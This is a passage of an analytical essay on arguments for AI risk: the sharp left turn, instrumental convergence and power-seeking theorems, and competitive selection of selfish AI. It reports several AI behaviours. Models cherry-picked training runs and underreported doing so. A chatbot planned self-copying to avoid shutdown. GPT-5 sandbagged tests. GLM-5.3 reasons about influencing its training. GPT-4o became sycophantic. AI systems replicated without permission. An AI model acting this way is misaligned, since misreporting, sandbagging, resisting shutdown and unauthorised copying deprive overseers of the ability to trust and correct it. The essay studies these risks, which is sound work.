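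Pope proposes a test that researchers can run without waiting for a jump in capability. He lists eight alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven advances in capability, such as better rules for dividing computation between a model's size and its data. He expects none of the advances to interfere badly with any of the techniques, and suggests that researchers pick some of the 88 pairs and check. He makes an exception for alignment methods that depend on a network's internal structure, because a new design could break them. Mowshowitz objects that these advances all come from systems of roughly similar ability, while the sharp left turn is a prediction about much more capable ones.

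Some recent evidence bears on whether good behaviour keeps up with ability. In Epoch's test, both models struggled to improve their score honestly, so they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky results. Their records show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Harder work gave these models new opportunities to mislead people, which their training didn't stop them from taking. However, the test didn't compare them with weaker models on the same task, so it can't show that the problem grows with ability. In the experiments on how trained goals generalise, good behaviour spread widely after some kinds of training and hardly at all after others.

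Soares would not count good results from current models against his view. He writes that a chimpanzee follows human cues better than a squirrel does, but that this is no reason to think a cleverer chimpanzee would give up its appetites for the sake of fitness. By the same reasoning, bad results from current models can do little to confirm his view. He admits it is inconvenient that his theory offers so little further warning. He says he could change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence or saw AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify those levels in advance.

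Faster research could also help alignment keep up, if AI systems can do alignment research too. But they do best on problems that people have already identified and can score. People would not be able to score the failure Soares predicts until after the jump, when the model might have reasons to hide it.

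## Instrumental convergence

Soares's imagined AI would have the same reason to resist shutdown with almost any other goal. The thesis of instrumental convergence extends this reasoning to other things that help achieve goals, such as resources. None of its premises is about evolution, though it can sound like another argument from evolution because animals also seek food and avoid death.

### The premises

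Steve Omohundro set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The system has a goal that reaches beyond its present task.
2. It plans, meaning that it predicts the results of its possible actions and picks those that serve the goal.
3. Continued existence and resources help with most goals of that kind.
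4. So the system will seek them, unless something prevents it.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, applies this to a robot that cares only about chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so it will resist anyone who tries to unplug it. It will also try to steal resources, break into other computers and copy itself. It doesn't need to fear death or dislike people to do any of this.

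Bostrom compares such means to filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but people do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with almost any aim they have. He also expects agents to protect their goals from change. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to stop engineers from making it want staples, since the world would then contain fewer paperclips. He considers protecting goals more fundamental than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops.

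An AI with a modest goal may still use a lot of resources. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that it had counted correctly. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the AI would still have a reason to continue if checking had no downside for it.

The argument applies to any system that fits the first two premises, however it came to exist. Omohundro included neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms among these systems. He mentioned evolution and markets as forces that make agents more consistent, which is part of the coherence argument. Instrumental convergence doesn't depend on that argument, because an agent can be far from perfectly consistent and still foresee that it will achieve nothing while it is off.

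### A drive and a means

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun use evolution to argue for the opposite conclusion. They think people fear an AI takeover because intelligence and dominance went together in our violent primate past. Intelligence can help an animal dominate others, as horns can, but neither makes the animal want to. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun see no reason for AI systems to have a survival instinct, because animals got theirs from natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

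According to *The Selfish Machine*, optimists think the comparison between evolution and AI breaks down here. They believe intelligent life that evolved in a distant galaxy might threaten us, but an intelligence we made ourselves would not.

Instrumental convergence concerns means to a goal, which are different from evolved drives. A drive to survive exists because ancestors that had it left more young. A mouse runs from a hawk's shadow without working out what its death would prevent, whereas a planner protects itself only if it works out that doing so serves its goal. The mouse and the planner can behave the same way until circumstances change. Suppose a robot's only goal is for Ann to get her coffee, and a second robot is ready to bring it. Shutting down the first robot no longer threatens that goal, so it has no reason to resist. A mouse still runs from the hawk even if its sister could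 raise its pups.

Zador and LeCun give a good reason not to expect an AI to enjoy power or resent rivals just because it is intelligent. But their argument doesn't rule out an AI seeking power as a means to another goal. They write that an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, and the first two premises describe a system that intelligently serves a lasting goal.

They could reply that designers can add a rule against harming people, and they mention Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics. Omohundro might partly agree, since he defines his drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They would then disagree about whether developers can make such a rule hold, and the absence of natural selection doesn't settle that.

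Language models also complicate the claim about drives. They did not evolve, but they could learn to imitate evolved drives from human-written text, much of which is about characters who fear death or want power.

### Two doors

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites Zador and LeCun among those who suspect that the worry about power-seeking AI comes from treating AI as human. It responds with theorems about planning agents with no built-in desire to survive.

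A small example shows how the theorems work. An agent faces two doors. The first opens into a lobby that leads to one outcome, and the second into a lobby that leads to three. The agent can't turn back, and the outcome it reaches is permanent. Suppose the outcomes are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 to the agent, but we don't know which is worth what. There are 24 ways to assign the values, and 18 of them put the 10 behind the second door. If all 24 are equally likely, the second door is the better choice three times in four.

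Suppose the outcome behind the first door is shutdown. The agent avoids it three times out of four, even though shutdown is as likely as any other outcome to be its favourite.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments in which each state has a reward and actions lead from one state to another. Suppose we can match every future available after one action with a similar future after a second action, and the second action also offers others. Then for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of rearranging them among the states favour the second action as favour the first. Shutdown leads to a single state that never changes, so its future is easy to match.

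They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{E}\left[V^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in the state now, and $V^*(s)$ is the total reward for following the best plan from there. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values each step compared with the one before. E averages over the goals the agent might have, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the first lobby has a power of 1/2 and the second has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three random draws.

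The result depends on both of the first two premises. An agent that doesn't plan and picks a door by tossing a coin uses each door half the time. So does an agent that plans but cares only about the next step, because either lobby may have the higher reward. An agent tends to avoid shutdown when it looks past the lobby.

The result doesn't require the agent to choose well. An agent that always chose its least favourite outcome would also use the second door three times in four, because its worst outcome is as likely as its best to be there. Turner and Tadepalli proved a broader result of this kind in 2022. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), their result covers decision-makers that someone could redirect toward any of a family of goals.

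### Training does not shuffle goals

The three-quarters figure comes from assigning values at random, which neither parents nor AI developers do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If we rearrange these values at random, a crime gets the highest value three times in four, as in the two-door example. But this doesn't make Thorstad lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing made his actual values far more likely than most of the rearrangements. He argues the same about an AI that can learn about morality and has had reasonably good training.

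Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also finds it plausible that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular desire. Gallow nevertheless assumes random desires, to see whether the argument works even then.

A defender of the theorems can reply that they apply to the cases where training fails. Suppose training gives an AI the intended goal, which includes accepting shutdown, 90% of the time, and otherwise leaves it with random values in the two-door example. It then avoids shutdown 7.5% of the time. If training works 99.9% of the time, this falls to 0.075%. The risk therefore depends mostly on how reliable training is, which we can't learn from the theorems. Failures also need not produce random goals, since a model that learns a slightly wrong idea of helpfulness might still accept shutdown.

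Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training, partly because language models understand what people mean. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows the model has the relevant concepts, but a model can give the right answer and still act differently, as MacDiarmid and colleagues' model did.

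Another gap between the theorems and trained models is that the theorems describe the best behaviour for a given reward function, whereas Turner has argued that trained models don't generally pursue reward. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal to learned behaviour, but makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

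### Worth having and worth pursuing

Gallow's main objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion pounds would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. We can add a cost to the two-door example. If each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lobbies don't matter, the second door is the best choice this often:

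| Cost of using the second door | How often it is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |

Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources and technology with few downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know what the downsides are for an AI without knowing its desires. That is partly right, but greater ability also makes failure less likely, and failure is bad for almost any goal.

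Gallow finds that rational agents with random desires lean toward only three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve their current desires, and those that give them more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. For example, an AI that only wants to bring you milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources on the way.

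Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. Suppose a surviving agent can always do nothing, with the same result as if it had been destroyed. Survival then gives it every option that destruction does, and usually more. If the agent gives up nothing by surviving, and its goals are random, it is therefore more likely to choose survival than destruction.

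But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. Tarsney proves this with a pair of options. With four possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. The table gives the average value that two kinds of agent can expect:

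| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the other wants a better chance at the one good outcome.

This problem disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no set of preferences over outcomes makes another position better. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about one with many rivals, for which a bid for power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

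Thorstad objects that even a real tendency to seek power may be far too weak to cause a catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with most goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He uses himself as an example: money would help with many of his goals, and he is glad to receive a salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Thorstad argues that the theorems, which are about keeping options open, give little support to the third claim.

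When one agent gains power, others don't always lose it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so easygoing that they will all accept whatever toppings anyone suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict becomes likely when agents want different things and won't give way.

Thorstad also questions whether it makes sense to count outcomes at all. Suppose developers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 outcomes and the other door has three, the earlier counting method predicts that the agent will enter Dreamland 97% of the time. If that were right, developers would have an easy way to make AI safe. But if the trick would fail because a sensible agent would see little difference between the sheep-counting outcomes, then the number of outcomes is a poor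 guide to what agents do.

The trick probably wouldn't work. An AI that wants paperclips would avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, because neither helps it make paperclips. This is a problem for the theorems as predictions, but less of a problem for the original argument, which relies on the AI having a goal in the outside world and not on the number of states.

### Where a lasting goal could come from

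Evolution and markets reward persistence directly. A mouse eaten by a hawk before breeding leaves no young, so selection can spread a fear of hawks among animals that have no long-term goals. A firm that runs out of money disappears, whatever its owner wanted. But selection favours an animal's survival only as far as it leads to more descendants. Pacific salmon, for example, die after spawning once.

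Each training step passes a model's updated parameters to the next, whether or not the model would act to protect them. In pretraining, a prediction gets the same score whether or not the model will exist afterwards. Training rewards persistence only if the score in an episode depends on it. In Turner and colleagues' example of Atari games, avoiding a virtual death helps an agent complete the game. The agent may learn to keep its character alive without learning to protect the computer it runs on.

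Whether training favours resisting interruption can depend heavily on how developers score an interruption. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each step there is a 5% chance that an operator presses a stop button. An agent that leaves the button alone finishes about 60% of the time. If hiding the button cuts the chance of a stop to 1% per step, the agent finishes about 90% of the time. Training that gives a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 for stopping will therefore favour hiding the button. If the agent also gets 1 for stopping when the operator asks, it gains nothing by hiding the button.

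Even an agent that learned to hide the button might care only about finishing the current task. Training does not directly reward anything that happens after the episode's final score, but it also doesn't remove a longer-term goal that produces the same behaviour during training as a short-term one. The agent that waited to go to corner B is an example. A user can also supply a lasting goal, and with it the first premise, by asking an AI agent to run a shop for a year.

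### Goals and self-protection in current models

In many tests of self-preservation, the researchers supply the goal. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes one in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. A fictional company email then explained that the company no longer wanted to do this, so it was shutting the chatbot down, and described how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". When the magazine asked him whether Anthropic's Claude has a survival instinct, he instead said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive.

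Hinton's first statement suggests a drive for self-protection, while the second describes self-protection as a means to a goal. The test supports the second much better, because the chatbot's instructions gave it a goal that it couldn't achieve after shutdown. The test is evidence that a lasting goal can lead a model to protect itself, but not that the model would have had such a goal without the instructions.

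Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5. According to *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the model sometimes did badly on tests on purpose to keep abilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions significantly affected how deceptive it was.

More recent observations don't depend on researchers supplying a goal. In October 2026, Apollo researchers Højmark and Newman reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will affect later training. Nobody asked it to, and the tests didn't mention training or future models. For example, it sometimes reasons that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. When deciding what to do, it also takes into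 account what kind of agent it wants to be in future situations.

This resembles goal protection more than a wish to survive. Bostrom considered goal protection more fundamental than survival for software, and it is one of the few tendencies that Gallow's analysis supports. GLM-5.3 seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning for deceptive alignment.

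Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this habit grew out of reinforcement learning, as the model learned to reason at length about tests and what would earn reward. OpenAI has seen similar reasoning in one of its models near the end of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. The reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. If the guess is right, a model can begin to reason about protecting its goals without natural selection having favoured survivors. However, GLM-5.3 reasons this way only occasionally, and its written reasoning doesn't show whether it would resist a change that its developers openly asked for.

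## The argument that competition will select for selfish AI

AI systems might also come to protect themselves because the ones that do so spread. Developers copy and build on successful systems and drop the others, which Hendrycks considers a form of natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues in four steps:

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. Later systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, imitate or extend them.
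3. Some systems spread more than others because of their traits.
4. Selection of this kind tends to favour selfish traits, so the most influential AIs will be selfish.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions, and AI development easily meets them. Even developers who train a model from scratch reuse designs, data and training methods. But web browsers and car designs meet the conditions too, so most of the dispute is about the fourth step.

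Hendrycks supports this argument with two examples. An AI agent that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option a law-abiding agent has, plus some others, so it will tend to earn more for its owner. And if a company can easily switch off one AI but depends on another for its daily operations, the second is more likely to survive, even if neither AI wants to.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a related argument about institutions. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do that work more cheaply, institutions that rely less on people may outcompete those that rely on them more, gradually reducing people's influence. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

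### What is it that spreads?

If an office runs 1,000 identical copies of a model and shuts down 900, the remaining 100 are no better at avoiding shutdown than the others were, so nothing has evolved. Selection can act when the office chooses between two different models, but developers usually replace both within a few years, and the methods used to build them last longer.

Hendrycks's browser example shows how much the choice of unit matters. Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft then built a new browser, Edge, on Chrome's underlying technology. Internet Explorer disappeared, but Microsoft survived and helped spread its competitor's technology. Similarly, a training method that produces flattering chatbots could spread through the industry even if the company that invented it failed.

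In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that this borrowing between rivals makes AI development less like typical natural selection. The large, planned changes that engineers make also have this effect. These changes fall under the transmission term of the Price equation, and they can outweigh selection. Engineers can try to remove a trait they dislike from the next model even if the last one sold well, but they can also add a trait on purpose because it sells.

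### How many rounds of selection?

Hendrycks expects AI to evolve very quickly, with several generations in a matter of minutes and perhaps billions in a human lifetime. Copying a program can take seconds, but a round of selection isn't complete until something determines which variants spread, and customers may take months to do that.

If each round of selection takes three months, ten years allow 40 rounds. Picking the best of eight systems each time supplies 3 bits of information, or 120 bits in total. That is far too little to turn random changes into a complicated strategy for deceiving people, but enough to spread several simple traits that training has already produced.

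Imitation can spread such a trait much faster than growth in market share. Suppose a flattering chatbot starts with 10% of the market, and the ratio of its users to an honest rival's grows by 2% a month. It would take about nine years to reach half the market. If the rival's developers notice the difference, they can make their next model flattering too.

Automated selection can be even faster. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the better versions produce more offspring. The system can run many rounds without waiting for customers. But people chose the coding tests used to rank the agents, so it selects for passing those tests.

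### When buyers choose what spreads

Hendrycks uses "selfish" more broadly than most people do, to mean spreading one's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. An AI that takes over someone's job therefore often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs.

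In this sense, a cheap translation program that puts translators out of work is selfish, and markets clearly favour selfish AI. But Hendrycks also concludes that the most influential AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. The translation program isn't evidence for this conclusion, because it spreads by doing what its buyers want.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. People control which AI systems get built and released, as breeders control which dogs mate, so they can select for obedience. Hendrycks had already argued that this control is limited, because developers choose under competitive pressure. If they pick whatever keeps them competitive, nearly all commercial AI development is natural selection, no matter who makes the choices.

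But competitive pressure favours what buyers will pay for. Whether that includes a harmful trait depends on whether buyers notice the harm and whether they are the ones who suffer it.

| Trait of an AI system | Who suffers | What buyers tend to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes files by mistake | The buyer, at once | Systems without the trait |
| Flatters its user | The buyer, slowly | Often systems with it |
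| Becomes hard to replace | The buyer, years later | Systems with it, if they are convenient at first |
| Breaks the law for its owner's profit | Other people | Systems with it, unless punishment is likely |

Law enforcement can change the last row. Suppose a law-abiding agent earns its owner £100,000 a year, and an agent that breaks the law when doing so is profitable earns £110,000 before fines. If the authorities catch 5% of offenders each year and fine them £100,000 each, the lawbreaking agent earns £105,000 on average after fines, and competition favours it. If they catch 15%, it earns £95,000, and competition favours the law-abiding agent.

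Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. Regulation, better engineering and passengers' preference for safe airlines all helped. Security failures that came to light after the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 led to expensive legal settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But a plane crash is an obvious harm to the airline's own customers, so aviation resembles the first row of the table and is weaker evidence about the other three.

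AI may also be harder to inspect than an aircraft. Boudry and Friederich accept this but note that farmers bred crops for millennia without understanding genes. They also acknowledge that some crops, such as varieties of potato, turned poisonous.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which limits how well tests can detect rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically in one of every 100,000 tasks on average, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests will show no such failure. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it will fail catastrophically about 100 times a day.

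### From user ratings to a flattering model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. The updated model praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and validated users' anger. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

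A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can make training favour flattery. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1 and a flattering one 0.8, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.9 and the flattering one 0.82. If they make up 40%, the frank answer scores 0.8 and the flattering one 0.84.

The update then did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

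Hendrycks had suggested in 2023 that rewarding models for what people like to hear could make them sycophantic. In this case, the mechanism was much quicker than natural selection because no rival had to lose customers first. Users' preferences became part of the reward, and gradient descent adjusted every parameter to increase that reward. In its account, OpenAI does not say that competition led it to use the ratings, but any company that needs to keep its users has a reason to want such data.

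GPT-4o's flattery was harmful, but it didn't require the model to have any desire to spread. OpenAI removed the update within days, which supports the comparison with domestication. But the flattery was so obvious that users complained publicly. A milder version might have pleased users just as much without being removed.

### AI systems that copy themselves

If AIs copied themselves onto other people's computers, buyers would no longer control which ones spread, just as breeders lose control when animals begin to choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection among such systems would probably favour selfish and dominant ones. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to do so without permission. Müller and colleagues don't attribute this copying to evolution, but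 they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

Attempts to remove these systems would then act as selection. Suppose a million copies are loose, and 1,000 of them happen to have a way to hide from a scanner that deletes 99% of the rest. The first scan leaves about 9,990 ordinary copies and all 1,000 hidden ones, so the hidden share rises from 0.1% to 9%. After a second scan it is 91%. The hidden copies become the majority in only two scans because some copies could already hide before the first one.

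Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs helping the defenders. The record of computer viruses is only partly reassuring, because viruses can't devise new strategies as a capable AI could. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators define measurable thresholds for when an AI deployment has become able to evolve.

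### Are firms misaligned optimizers?

Some people argue that companies are already powerful optimizers that don't share our goals. A company can plan, gather resources and outlast its founders. It may pollute a river even though none of its employees wants it to, and a manager who refuses to go along may lose the job to someone who will. Companies also lobby to change the rules that constrain them, much as an AI might tamper with its reward.

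However, a polluting company may be doing exactly what its owners want. If so, the problem is that the target leaves out the neighbours, which is more like a badly chosen reward than inner misalignment. A closer parallel is a department that a company creates to serve its customers but that mainly protects its own budget. Hendrycks notes that departments have an incentive to make the rest of the company depend on them.

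Such conflicts also make it harder to treat an organisation as one optimizer. In 2010, the US Department of Agriculture urged Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration urged them to eat less saturated fat.

The earlier evidence on firms also counts against the idea that market selection has made them efficient profit-seekers. Profitability was only weakly related to which young American firms survived, and, as Yudkowsky argued, companies copy themselves too poorly for selection to build complex designs. Firms probably pursue profit in large part because their owners, investors and managers want them to.

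Companies therefore show that a system can cause harm that few of its members want, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous an AI would be. People do a company's thinking, at human speed. Its employees can refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists, and its customers need wages to buy anything.

*Gradual Disempowerment* warns about what happens when AI removes those limits. Suppose one group of companies keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows by 3% a year, while another leaves those decisions to AI and grows by 5%. If they start at the same size, the second group will be 2.6 times as large as the first after 50 years. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one possible result, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities.

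Institutions can keep serving people they don't depend on if those people have secure legal rights. Many governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes aren't very accountable to their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that it will matter a great deal who owns AI companies and who can vote on the rules before people lose their economic importance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios also assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption might be wrong, because people who are losing their jobs might interrupt AI development.

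### How much slack competitors have

A company's slack is how much it can give up without losing its place to a rival. Competition can force companies to adopt a harmful practice only if they have little slack. In the manufacturing data, highly productive firms hardly outgrew less productive ones, so ordinary companies seem to have a lot of slack. AI companies may have less, because each new model can quickly make the previous one unattractive.

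Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay very substantial because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

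The delay may set progress back by much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The delay is therefore weak evidence that an AI company can withstand a large sacrifice, although the company could still lose customers by releasing a model later.

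Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that following this rule throughout a rapid acceleration in AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the project thinks would delay full automation by about two months.

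If a law binds every competitor, none of them falls behind the others by obeying it. But an American law does not bind Chinese companies, which Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

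Competition can also spread safer practices. When new employees chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so companies have reason to heed their preferences, as airlines do with passengers' preferences.

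Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that applicants may name a practice just to fit in, which would mislead other companies about what attracts recruits. Mowshowitz sees a larger problem in Anthropic also encouraging its rivals to race toward superintelligence, while even Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low.

A company may keep racing even when it could afford to stop. One reader of Amodei's announcement imagined a developer that thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the developer builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. That developer would see stopping alone as a mistake. Every company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can reason the same way, so they may all continue even if each would prefer that everyone stopped.
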